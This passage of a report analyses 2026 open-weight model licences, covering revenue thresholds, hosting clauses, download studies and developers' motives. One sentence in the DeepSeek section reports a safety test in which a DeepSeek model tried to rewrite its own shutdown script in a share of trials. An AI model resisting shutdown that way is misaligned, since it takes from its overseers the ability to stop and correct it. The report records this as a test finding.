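The clause also counts the revenue of the user's employer. Read literally, it stops a bank clerk from running Devstral 2 at home to write a game unrelated to the bank. Researchers at large universities may also be barred, since some universities take in well over $20 million a month. However, Mistral may not have meant to count a university's income as revenue.

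In accounting, a company's "consolidated" figures include the subsidiaries it controls but not its parent, so a small subsidiary of a large group could argue that only its own revenue counts. Moonshot and Alibaba avoid this in their licences by adding the revenue of "affiliates", a term that normally includes parent and sister companies.

A one-month test also produces odd results for seasonal businesses. A toy maker that earns $12 million in most months and $30 million in December would lose its rights in January and regain them in February. The licence has no provision for products the toy maker already runs on the model.

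The licence's name is a poor guide to its terms. Moonshot also called its Kimi K2 licence "Modified MIT", but it only requires large products to display the model's name. Mistral AI's *Introducing* (2025), the launch announcement, describes Devstral 2 as "open-source and permissively licensed". That description does fit Devstral Small 2, which Mistral released at the same time under Apache 2.0 and which companies of any size may use.

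### Kimi K3 and hosting businesses

Moonshot's July 2026 licence for Kimi K3 sets a revenue threshold for companies that sell access to models. If a company or an affiliate runs a model-as-a-service business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any consecutive 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose".

Moonshot AI's definition of "model as a service" requires customers to have meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data, and is almost the same as the one Z.ai uses for its GLM-5.3 security review. Like Z.ai's, it excludes companies that only relay requests, and end-user products that embed the model in particular features or "harnesses" (the software around a model that supplies it with instructions and tools).

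A company that sells API access to its own copy of K3 is a model-as-a-service business. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to other companies' servers, seems to be a relay. Willison noted that OpenRouter already offered K3 from seven providers when Moonshot released the weights. The providers that run the model on their own servers are the ones that have to check their revenue.

Chatbots are harder to classify because their users control the input. Without its exclusion for end-user products, the definition of model as a service would cover nearly every chatbot. A booking assistant on a travel site easily fits that exclusion. An app that lets users choose a model, write its system prompt and adjust its settings is much closer to an API. A coding assistant probably falls outside the definition because its software is a harness, unless the company also sells direct access to the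 model.

A company does not need the agreement for internal use, or if it accesses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner. A cloud company may therefore use K3 to summarise its staff meetings without one. But use counts as internal only if it does not make the model, its capabilities or its outputs available to third parties. On a literal reading, the cloud company would need an agreement before its staff could use K3 to draft emails to customers, because the customers would receive the model's outputs.

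### Alibaba's two licences

Alibaba has moved back and forth on commercial terms. 周一笑 reports that Alibaba's first Qwen licence, in 2023, required businesses with 100 million monthly users to apply for permission, and that the company later moved many of its models to Apache 2.0. In August 2026 it released its largest open-weight model under a custom licence, the Qwen3.8-Max License. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable model is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and "Qwen3.8-Max" is the hosted version, which has extra features such as image input.

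The licence covers two kinds of business, model as a service and "AI Work Assistant". eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that a company in either business needs a separate licence if its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months, and that internal use is exempt. 周一笑 adds that the total includes affiliates' revenue. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) notes that the licence excludes no countries.

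*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* instead applies the threshold to services "built on Qwen3.8-Max with revenue over $50 million annually". If only the service's revenue counted, a large cloud company could host the model freely until its Qwen revenue passed $50 million a year. The other accounts are more specific about whose revenue counts, and they match Moonshot's own clause, so the threshold probably applies to the group's total revenue.

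Later that month, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview of its next architecture, under a different licence, Qwen's Community License 1.0. This licence covers the same two kinds of business but has no revenue threshold, so even an individual selling API access to Flash-Next needs a separate licence from Alibaba. The exemption for internal use is almost the same as Moonshot's and also depends on keeping the outputs away from third parties.

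The Community License defines an AI Work Assistant as "an independent AI-powered product primarily designed for AI-assisted coding or office productivity". Its two examples, Qoder and QwenWork, are Alibaba's own products. The definition leaves out:

- Single-purpose AI tools, such as a translation tool.
- Assistants designed mainly for another field, such as shopping or maps.
- Assistants that are a feature of a product with a different primary purpose.

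A photo-editing program with a built-in helper is safe under the last of these exclusions. A word processor with an AI panel is a harder case, because its primary purpose is office productivity. Its maker could argue that it isn't an "independent AI-powered product", since people can use it without the AI. The status of an assistant that drafts contracts for lawyers is also uncertain, because drafting documents is office work even though law is a different field from office productivity.

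The Community License has another gap that matters to many more companies. Its definition of model as a service excludes relays but, unlike Moonshot's, does not exclude end-user products. A shopping chatbot is not an AI Work Assistant, because the license lists shopping and map assistants as exceptions to that definition. But those exceptions don't apply to model as a service, and the chatbot might count as that because shoppers decide what to type. Given the exceptions it listed, Alibaba is very unlikely to have intended this, but a company about to launch a chatbot on Flash-Next would be wise to get Alibaba's answer in writing.

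### Llama's cap of 700 million users

Llama's cap affects far fewer companies because the threshold is so high. Under the Llama 4 licence, a company must request a licence from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta can refuse the request. The clause dates from Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, so the relevant month was June (Fortune, 2023). Meta used the same wording for Llama 3.2.

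Users are counted once for each version. A company that had 600 million users when Llama 4 came out in April 2025 may keep using the model after passing 700 million, and so may a company founded the following month that grows even larger. If Meta releases another version under the same terms, both must check their user numbers again. A company that was above the cap in March 2025 still needs Meta's permission to use Llama 4, even if it has since lost half its users.

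The cap counts users of all the group's products, including those that don't use Llama. Internal use is not exempt. The owner of a messaging app with 800 million users would have needed permission to run Llama 4 in its payroll department, while an oil company with far higher revenue and few online users would not.

The clause does not specify whether someone who uses two of a group's apps counts once or twice. SK Telecom's guide counts unique users, which is the usual meaning of the term, but a group whose apps share users may not know how many unique users it has. This matters only for groups near the cap.

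### MiniMax M3 and one-time notice

One participant in the M2.7 discussion advised MiniMax to require a commercial licence only above a certain size, arguing that the smaller amounts were not worth fighting over. MiniMax did something similar with M3 two months later. A business needs prior written authorisation if the products or services it uses M3 for earn more than $20 million a year. A business below that threshold must send one email but can start without waiting for a reply. Both groups must also display the model's name.

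Only revenue from "such products and services", meaning those that use M3, counts. A conglomerate can therefore put M3 in a small new product after sending the notice, however much the rest of the group earns. The plural suggests that a company with ten such products at $3 million each must add up their revenue and ask for authorisation. The licence does not specify which 12 months make up a year, or how to treat a product that has been on sale for only two months.

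M3's licence leaves out the list of free personal uses that MiniMax had added for M2.7, and has no exemption for internal use. A retailer whose retail service earns far more than $20 million would probably need authorisation to plan deliveries with M3, because it would be seeking a commercial advantage and the planning would support that service. If the retailer argued that back-office planning is not use "for" its products or services, it would have to rely on the licence's main grant, which covers only "non-commercial purposes", and it might end up with no permission at all.

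On MiniMax's discussion page for M3, users thanked the company for the change, but one complained that "commercial use" was still ambiguous. The user wrote that a strict reading would require permission and a label for almost everything, but that many people believed the terms applied only to companies that sold the model as a service. The terms do not support that narrower reading, because their definition of commercial use is not limited to hosted services.

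### Four firms under seven licences

Suppose four firms download each model and run it themselves. None has affiliates, and all had far fewer than 700 million users when Meta released Llama 4. Their revenue is spread evenly over the year, and the firm that makes the coding assistant has no other product. "Free" means that the firm does not have to ask permission or notify anyone, although it may still have to display the model's name.

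| Model | Hosting start-up, $19 million a year | Retailer, $5 billion a year, internal use only | Coding assistant, $60 million a year | Cloud company, $10 billion a year, has just begun hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Permission | Permission | Permission | Permission |
| Devstral 2 | Free | Permission | Free | Permission |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Permission | Free | Permission | Permission |
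| Qwen3.8-Max | Free | Free | Permission | Permission |
| Kimi K3 | Free | Free | Probably free | Permission |
| MiniMax M3 | Notice | Probably permission | Permission | Unclear |
| Llama 4 | Free | Free | Free | Free |

The retailer earns about $417 million a month, so it needs a commercial licence to use Devstral 2. It may use either Qwen model because it does not share the outputs. The coding assistant earns $5 million a month, well below Mistral's limit, so it does not need a commercial licence for Devstral 2. It does need a licence from Alibaba for both Qwen models because it competes with Qoder.

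The coding assistant's revenue is three times the threshold in Kimi K3's licence, so the company can use K3 without Moonshot's agreement only because of the licence's exclusion for harnesses. If the company starts selling API access to any model, even one it trained itself, it becomes a model-as-a-service business and needs Moonshot's agreement to keep K3 in its coding product.

The cloud company needs an agreement for K3 before it earns anything from hosting the model, because its existing revenue counts. For M3, it needs authorisation if the "service" is the whole cloud platform, but only has to send an email if the service is the new M3 endpoint, which has earned almost nothing and so falls below the threshold. The product-based wording favours the endpoint reading, but MiniMax could reasonably argue that customers buy access to the platform.

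周一笑 reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. That is far below the revenue thresholds for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and M3's licence would require only a notice. But SiliconFlow would need a separate licence to host Alibaba's Flash-Next, which, unlike Qwen3.8-Max, has no revenue threshold.

A start-up with $19 million in revenue also needs to plan ahead, because growth of just over 5 percent would take it past Kimi K3's threshold, even if all the growth came from hosting other developers' models. The licence has no grace period, and Moonshot has no duty to offer an agreement, so the start-up could have to negotiate over a service its customers already depend on. A later fall in revenue might not restore its rights, because the test is whether revenue exceeded $20 million over "any" 12 months. The start-up would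 do better to approach Moonshot before it reaches the threshold, while it can still host K3 without an agreement and has time to move its customers to another model if the talks fail.

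## How common each restriction is

Most of the models people download carry no terms like those in Kimi K3's licence. In the first eight months of 2025, a little over half the downloads of popular models on Hugging Face were of models with permissive or similarly open licences, and almost a third were of models with no documented licence. About one download in ten was of a model with an acceptable use policy, and fewer than one in twenty-five was of a gated model.

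These figures come from Longpre and colleagues, whose data cover the longest period. Other researchers have put the share of models with use restrictions at 12, 21 and 24 percent, and published claims disagree on whether it is rising or falling. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers count.

### Five years of downloads

Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The logs contain 2.2 billion downloads, with at most one counted per user, per model, per day. The team excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 percent of downloads.

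Longpre and colleagues could not inspect all 851,000 models by hand, so they took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the lists contained only 2,875 different models, which received 49.6 percent of all downloads. Four trained annotators opened each model's page and recorded, among other things, whether it had a gate. The published instructions for annotators do not mention licences, so the licence types seem to come from Hugging Face's own metadata.

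An expert checked about a tenth of the labels and found every field at least 90 percent accurate. That accuracy is adequate for a category that covers half of all downloads, but less adequate for gates, which cover 1 to 3 percent, because mislabelling a few popular models could create or hide a year-to-year change.

The main analysis also excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, because old software keeps downloading old models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads OPT-125M, a small 2022 model that hardly anyone uses, as part of its routine testing. The analysis therefore mostly describes the terms on fairly new models.

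| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) | 2025 against all earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: accept conditions | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 1.2× |
| Gate: accept conditions and share information | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.7× |
| Attribution licence | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 1.6× |
| Licence with acceptable use policy | 0.0% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 0.9× |
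| Open-use licence | 81.4% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 55.1% | 0.9× |
| No documented licence | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% | 1.1× |

### Did restrictions increase?

Longpre and colleagues conclude that "model gating, attribution requirements, and use-condition licenses all increased". Their figures support this from some starting points but not others.

Access gates, attribution requirements and acceptable use policies all became more common after 2022, when each was at or near zero. After 2024, the stricter kind of gate rose slightly, from 1.1 to 1.2 percent, but the lighter kind fell by more, so gated downloads overall fell from 4.4 to 3.6 percent. Attribution requirements fell from 3.3 to 3.0 percent, and acceptable use policies stayed at 9.7 percent, well below their 2023 level.

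The multipliers in the last column don't show this because they compare 2025 with all earlier years pooled. Attribution's multiplier of 1.6 implies an average of about 1.9 percent before 2025. The years when hardly any model had such a licence pull that average down, so a category can have a large multiplier even if it shrank in 2025. Acceptable use policies have a multiplier below one, which means they were less common in 2025 than even their pooled average.

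Open-use licences' share of downloads fell by 27 points between the period up to 2022 and 2023, and has since moved between 54 and 58 percent with no clear direction, so the claim of a "steep decline" fits only the initial drop. Over the whole period, models with no documented licence gained the most share, at 13.9 points. Licences with acceptable use policies, which Longpre and colleagues describe as the main replacement, gained 9.7.

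Non-commercial licences reportedly rose too, but they have no row in the table, which leaves out categories that failed a statistical test. The four licence rows add up to about 99 percent of downloads in every period. If each model has one licence type, as those totals suggest, non-commercial licences can't have accounted for much more than 1 percent in any period.

The jump in acceptable use policies in 2023 probably came from the growth of diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. They went from 0.1 percent of downloads to 20 percent that year, and Stable Diffusion's licence included a list of prohibited uses. The later fall is harder to explain, because diffusion models kept their share (19.5 percent in 2025). People may have moved to image models with other licences, or to copies whose uploaders left the licence out.

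The 3 percent in the attribution row probably covers only licences whose main condition is credit, such as Creative Commons Attribution. MIT and Apache 2.0 both require users to keep notices, so the figure would be far larger if it included every duty to give credit. Llama's licence requires credit and also has an acceptable use policy, but it can appear in only one of the two rows if each model is assigned a single type. The 3 percent therefore doesn't show how many downloads come with a duty to display "Built with Llama" or a similar credit.

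### Counting RAIL licences

McDuff and colleagues counted licensed repositories instead of downloads. In September 2022, just after Stable Diffusion's release, 209 of these repositories (1 percent) had a RAIL licence. The figure rose to 4,035 (10 percent) by January 2023 and to 41,700 out of 174,163 (24 percent) by January 2024. By then RAIL was the second most common type of licence on the site, after Apache.

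The share of models with use restrictions rose from near zero to over 20 percent in the 18 months from mid-2022. A large part of this growth was probably hobbyists uploading their own versions of one model, Stable Diffusion. Text-to-image models were the most common type under licences with use restrictions, and anyone who shares a modified Stable Diffusion must pass on its restrictions. The growth therefore doesn't mean that tens of thousands of developers each thought about misuse and chose to restrict it.

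Measured by downloads, RAIL ranked only fourth in January 2024, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

McDuff and colleagues repeated the count in 2025, scanning 1.7 million models and finding licences on almost 650,000. Of these, 12.1 percent, or roughly 78,000, had RAIL licences and 61.5 percent had open-source licences. The paper describes this as "increasing adoption". The number of models with RAIL licences had risen since the earlier count, but their share had halved.

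The two counts may not be strictly comparable. The later paper does not distinguish RAIL licences from other licences with use restrictions, so its 12.1 percent may include Llama. The earlier paper counted 3,566 Llama 2 repositories separately. Adding them would raise the January 2024 share to 26 percent and make the fall steeper.

### How one dataset can show a rise and a fall

Suppose a website hosts ten models in its first year, and the only one with use restrictions is very popular. In the second year, hobbyists upload four modified versions of that model, which almost nobody downloads. Other developers add six permissively licensed models, and several of these become popular.

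| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted models | 1 of 10 (10%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Downloads of restricted models | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |

The share of models with restrictions more than doubled, from 10 to 25 percent, while the share of downloads going to restricted models fell from 50 to 20 percent. The share of models is more useful for learning what terms uploaders choose or have to accept, while the share of downloads better reflects the terms a typical user is under.

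The choice of denominator can also change how common a restriction appears. In the data from Longpre and colleagues, acceptable use policies covered 9.7 percent of all downloads in both 2024 and 2025. Among downloads with a documented licence, their share rose from 13.4 to 14.1 percent, because the share of downloads with no documented licence grew. The 12.1 percent that McDuff and colleagues found among licensed models is under 5 percent of all the models they scanned.

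### Every model, or the popular ones

In the broadest count, RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found no licence on almost 70 percent of them. More than two thirds of the rest had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Apache was about two and a half times as common as MIT. OpenRAIL came next and was the largest category that is neither approved by the Initiative nor specific to one family of models. Unapproved licences therefore cover roughly a tenth of all models at most, and some, such as Creative Commons Attribution, restrict very little.

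Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found an explicit licence on 85 percent. How heavily models are used helps explain the gap between 15 percent unlicensed and almost 70 percent. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), about 200 models, or 0.01 percent of those on Hugging Face, receive nearly half of all downloads. Hardly anyone uses most of the others, so their uploaders have little reason to fill in a licence field.

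Among the top 500, Chae and colleagues found:

- 307 models (61.4 percent) under permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT.
- 89 models (17.8 percent) under custom licences with use terms, such as Llama's, DeepSeek's and the RAILs.
- 17 Gemma models (3.4 percent), which have a separate use policy.

The last two groups make up the 21.2 percent with an acceptable use policy. Another 12 models had some other licence, which would include any Modified MIT licence. So outside licences with use policies, display clauses like Kimi K2's and size limits like Devstral 2's were still rare among popular models in January 2026.

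Chae and colleagues' figure of 21.2 percent is more than twice the 9.7 percent that Longpre and colleagues found for 2025, but the two are measured differently. Chae and colleagues count all models equally, from the first to the 500th, while Longpre and colleagues measure a share of downloads, which depends mostly on the most downloaded models. The two teams may also have ranked models differently, since Longpre and colleagues exclude old models that software downloads automatically. The five months between the two datasets could account for part of the gap, but the figures don't show that the share doubled in that time.

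Gabriel Toscano of Duke University searched Hugging Face for models tagged "open" or "open source" and analysed about 20,000 of them. According to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, nearly 60 percent had no licence, about 23 percent had Apache 2.0, and a small but growing share had custom or restrictive licences. Toscano described the search results as noisy, and a model can have the word "open" in its tags for many reasons.

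*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that over a third of the items studied, which were of several types, had no licence declaration. It also reports that the Llama and Gemma licences appear almost exclusively on language models. A count that includes speech recognisers and image classifiers will therefore understate how common these licences are among the models someone choosing a chatbot would consider.

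| Study | Date of data | What it counts | Models with use restrictions | No licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, first count | January 2024 | Repositories with a licence | 24.0% (RAIL only) | Excluded |
| McDuff and colleagues, second count | 2025 | Repositories with a licence | 12.1% | Excluded |
| Longpre and colleagues | January to August 2025 | Downloads of popular models | 9.7% | 31.2% |
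| Open Source Initiative (Toscano) | 2025 | Models tagged "open" | Small but growing | Nearly 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded models | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| RedMonk | May 2026 | All models | Not measured | Almost 70% |

### Tags and licence texts

A scan of millions of models has to rely on licence tags, and even an accurate tag can leave out significant restrictions. For example, RedMonk's method would count Apertus 1.5 as open source despite the use policy at its access gate.

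People who read the documents have to decide instead what counts as a restriction. Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's separate usage policy for Qwen, which seems right, since users may never see it. But Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the top 500, so counting the policy would have nearly doubled the share of models with an acceptable use policy, from 21.2 to 40.4 percent.

The set of models counted as "OSI-approved" can also change without any developer changing its terms. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for AI models. Nvidia already uses it for 19 models, and IBM and Poolside use it for others, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026). If the Initiative approves the licence, all of these models will count as OSI-approved.

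The 3.6 percent figure for gated models is a fair estimate of how often users go through a gate, but it underestimates how often they use a model that its developer gated, because some use ungated copies. One converted copy of Llama 3.2 received 1 percent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and an annotator would have recorded a gate for it only if the person who made the copy had added one.

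Longpre and colleagues describe the 3.6 percent as a share of all model downloads, but their gate labels cover only the 2,875 popular models. They also acknowledge that their licence and gate data come from each model's page as it stood when they collected the data. If a developer gated a model at launch and removed the gate six months later, all its earlier downloads would count as ungated. Models that developers had withdrawn are missing.

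### What changed in 2026

All the percentages above predate the new restrictions on large models. The download study ends in August 2025, the top-500 count dates from January 2026 and RedMonk's scan from May. The licences for Kimi K3, MiniMax H3, GLM-5.3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model appeared in July and August. None of the studies measured revenue thresholds, country exclusions or bans on training rival models as separate categories, so there is no baseline for these restrictions.

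Repeating the old counts would not help much, because four new models among 2.9 million would not visibly change any restriction's share of models. Download counts would also understate the new models' importance, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, as RedMonk notes, is impractical to run locally. Most people will use it through a hosting company, which can download the weights once and serve thousands of customers. The K3 licence mainly targets these hosting companies.

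A better measure for clauses like these would be how much text hosted models process under each licence. RedMonk relays a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5 percent of business use on the marketplace OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63 percent in the summer of 2026. If that is roughly right, a few Chinese developers' licences now matter far more than their share of repositories suggests. But OpenRouter is a flawed sample. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures favour models that people can't get through an API elsewhere.

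The nearest thing to such a measure covers only ten models. Mozilla's first *State of Open Source AI* report ranked open models by use, and the Open Source Initiative reported in August 2026 that it had approved the licences of half of the top ten. A single licence change would change that share by ten percentage points.

RedMonk also tracks 96 prominent models, open and closed, and classed 51 percent of them as "open in some fashion" in September 2026. This figure is weak evidence about restrictions, because the category can include both a model under Apache and a model that large hosts need permission to sell. RedMonk considers the trend unclear. Alibaba, for example, used both Apache 2.0 and a restrictive licence for its Qwen3.8 models. The Open Source Initiative is more confident and writes of "a surge of openness" in 2026. But much of its evidence concerns how many AI projects are public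 and how much people use open models, and both can grow while licence terms get stricter.

Longpre and colleagues maintain a live dashboard with newer download data. The dataset behind it covers weekly downloads from February 2025 onwards and is updated daily. It relies on Hugging Face's public download figures, which are less precise than the internal logs, and includes no updated percentages for gates or licences. The original annotators chose their models from weeks up to August 2025, so someone would have to label the popular models of 2026 before the dashboard could show a trend in gating. The Open Source Initiative plans to measure trends in open AI through a new fellowship but has not yet published results.

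Whoever does the next count should sort licences by clause, because Hugging Face's "other" tag is applied to both Kimi K2's display clause and Devstral 2's limit on company size.

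## Why developers impose restrictions, and why some drop them

Most of the restrictions that appeared in 2026 are aimed at companies that host models. The commercial argument for them has four steps:

1. Training a leading model is very expensive, and the developer pays before it has a single customer.
2. If the weights are public under a permissive licence, any company may run the model and sell the answers.
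3. Customers tend to buy from a company that already has their business and enough chips, which usually means a big cloud company.
4. The developer therefore recovers little of its cost unless it keeps a claim on what large hosts earn.

The third step is strongest for very large models. Analysts cited in 凤凰网's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026) think most businesses can't realistically build the infrastructure to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Moonshot couldn't meet the demand alone either. After K3's launch, it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to save computing power for customers who had already paid, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. Moonshot needed other companies to host K3, and it wanted a share of what they earned.

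The last step in this argument is weak. Moonshot already had a commercial partnership with Fireworks in March 2026, when the licence for Kimi K2.5 only required large products to show the model's name. So hosts have reasons to deal with a developer even when the licence doesn't force them to. Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the cloud company DigitalOcean, gave two such reasons when he confirmed an agreement with Moonshot to Reuters. 周一笑 reports that the paid arrangement includes help with optimising the deployment and early access to the next models. A developer could sell both even if it released its model under an MIT licence. The K3 clause adds another reason, because a large host that turns Moonshot down has no permission to sell the model.

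### What happened when software companies did this

周一笑 notes that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp all changed their open-source licences because cloud companies were hosting their software without paying. MongoDB went first, in 2018. Its database had been under the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version as a service to publish the modifications. The new licence required hosts to publish the code for almost their entire service. Elastic, which makes search software, dropped the Apache 2.0 licence in 2021, and HashiCorp barred the use of its software in competing products in 2023.

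But the last open version of each program stayed open. Amazon developed OpenSearch from Elastic's code, and a group of companies developed OpenTofu from HashiCorp's Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure. Elastic added the AGPL as an option in 2024, which made its software open source again. Redis, another database company, did the same in 2025, about a year after restricting its licence. MongoDB and HashiCorp had not returned to open-source licences by then.

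Model developers have less to fear from this kind of split. Volunteers can keep improving the last open version of a database, but they can't turn Kimi K2.5 into K3 without paying for a lot of training. A rich company can do something similar, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on K2.5. But most hosts that want to avoid a restricted model can realistically only switch to another developer's model.

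In the discussion of MiniMax's M2.7 licence, one user recommended the AGPL as a tested way to deal with commercial hosting. The AGPL probably wouldn't have helped MiniMax much, because a host that runs the weights unchanged has no modifications to publish. MongoDB had also tried the AGPL for much the same purpose and given it up.

### What the restrictions have earned

Goldman Sachs predicted in July 2026 that Chinese developers could start charging cloud platforms to host their models. Dina (2026) calls this a move to "paid weights" in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*. A month later, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Moonshot sought a revenue share of up to 30 percent, in line with terms it had outlined to other large customers, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon,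 Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

The two sides still had to settle how to split the revenue, who could access customer data, and how to count and audit tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. The last is difficult for Moonshot because the tokens pass through the host's servers and the host counts them.

At least one of these negotiations seems to have succeeded. K3 went on sale on Amazon's platform on 18 September, according to 光锥智能's *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026). *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reports that the usage-based revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect and that Alibaba Cloud had made a similar deal. 钛媒体's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* says this is the first time a Chinese developer has supplied the world's three largest clouds on a revenue-sharing basis, but Amazon is the only one of the three that it names as offering K3.

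In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would sell Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first model in the series that follows K3. The announcement lists prices but doesn't mention a revenue share.

| Company | What is known about its deal with Moonshot | Moonshot's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chinasoft, a Chinese IT services company | Stock exchange filing of 20 July 2026 discloses revenue sharing | Not disclosed |
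| DigitalOcean | Chief executive confirmed a commercial agreement | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | Sells K3, with usage-based sharing according to 吕 | Not disclosed |
| Alibaba Cloud | Sells K3 under a similar arrangement, according to 吕 | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | In talks in August, sells K3.1 Pro from November | No share announced |
| Google | In talks in August | No deal announced |

Chinasoft's agreement covers revenue from tokens generated by Kimi models and "other derived income", according to the Chinese wording quoted in 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. The 30 percent figure comes from unnamed sources and is the highest share Moonshot has requested, so it doesn't show that any of these companies pays that much.

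As a cloud company, Alibaba shares K3 revenue with Moonshot. As a developer, it requires other hosts to get a licence for Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It could use this requirement to ask for a share of their revenue, but the confirmed deals that 周一笑 listed in late August were all Moonshot's.

Nobody has shown that these clauses bring in much money. 周一笑 concluded in August that they had created a basis for negotiation but not a significant source of income for anyone. The Amazon deal is an important advance on that, but the sums are still secret. To collect $100 million a year at the full 30 percent, Moonshot would need its partners to sell about $333 million of Kimi services. That is slightly more than Moonshot's own annual recurring revenue, which, according to a report relayed by 晚点LatePost, had only just passed $300 million in mid-June, a month before K3 came out. Amazon and Microsoft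 could conceivably sell that much, but SiliconFlow could not, since 30 percent of its entire 2025 revenue would have been about $2.3 million.

晚点LatePost reported in early September that Moonshot had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. A public prospectus could give better figures on how much of the company's revenue comes from hosts.

A revenue share can help the developer even if it brings in little money, because it makes it harder for hosts to undercut the developer's own service. Moonshot charges about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. 腾讯科技 found that Together AI and Modal, which run K3 on their own hardware, charge about the same, and that DigitalOcean and some others charge slightly less. It was surprised, because the hosts have different costs and could set their own prices, but it found no evidence that Moonshot had told them what to charge.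 Hosts that owe Moonshot a large part of each sale can't cut their prices very far, so prices would cluster somewhat even without an agreement.

### Quality, lawsuits and safety

MiniMax gave a different reason for requiring permission to use M2.7 commercially. Ryan Lee wrote that some hosts had served degraded copies, using the wrong prompt template or silently swapping in something else, and that hosts who did the work properly were going unnoticed among the rest.

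An agreement with a host can address this problem. DigitalOcean, for example, tested its K3 service against Moonshot's benchmarks, according to 腾讯科技. But the M2.7 licence sets no quality standard, and its ban on unauthorised commercial use also covers businesses that run the model privately, where no customer could mistake it for MiniMax's service. Concern about quality may explain why MiniMax wanted control over hosts, but it doesn't explain why the clause is so broad.

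Lee's other explanation is more persuasive. He told users that people inside MiniMax had disagreed over whether to release the weights at all, and that this licence was the best result he could get. He warned that mass complaints would make it harder for him to argue for the next release. One user had found a milder licence in the repository's history from six hours before the public release, which is consistent with a dispute that lasted until the end.

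If Lee is right, the alternative to a restrictive licence was sometimes no release, and people who compare M2.7 with an MIT-licensed model are using the wrong baseline. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and it is convenient for a company facing criticism. Several users thanked him. Another replied "if you are closed, say it", and added that not knowing whether they might someday earn a cent from their work could push them to another model.

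MiniMax says H3 excludes the United States because of legal exposure, which has little to do with hosting revenue. The exclusion loses MiniMax potential users in a rich market, but the loss is smaller than it looks because MiniMax sells API access there.

Z.ai cites safety as its reason for reviewing very large hosts that want to use GLM-5.3. DeepSeek instead makes its safety decision before release and leaves the licence unchanged. Under its policy of 3 December 2026, described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will continue to release open weights, mainly under the MIT licence, but will require separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. It will compare each model with its rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

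- A model that is weaker than the best existing open-weight model in an area can go through the standard release procedure.
- A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the leading closed ones, needs extra safeguards, further tests and approval from an ethics committee.
- A model that reaches the level of the leading closed models also needs an analysis showing a safety margin below critical thresholds.

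DeepSeek will run the tests without its server-side filters, because people who download the weights don't get the filters. About a week before the policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them.

This approach addresses a weakness of licence terms, which criminals can ignore. Its weakness is that the lowest tier depends on what competitors have already released. If another developer publishes a model that is very good at hacking, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one under its standard procedure. That has some logic, since attackers would already have the stronger model, but it also means the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone who uses the same rule. And if DeepSeek does withhold its best models,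 users will lose more than they do under K3's licence, which lets them download the model.

### How developers earn money under permissive licences

DeepSeek released new weights for its V4-Pro model under the MIT license on 13 August 2026. On the same day, it announced that the peak price of output on its own service would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. This looks reckless under the commercial argument above, because any host could download the new weights and charge less.

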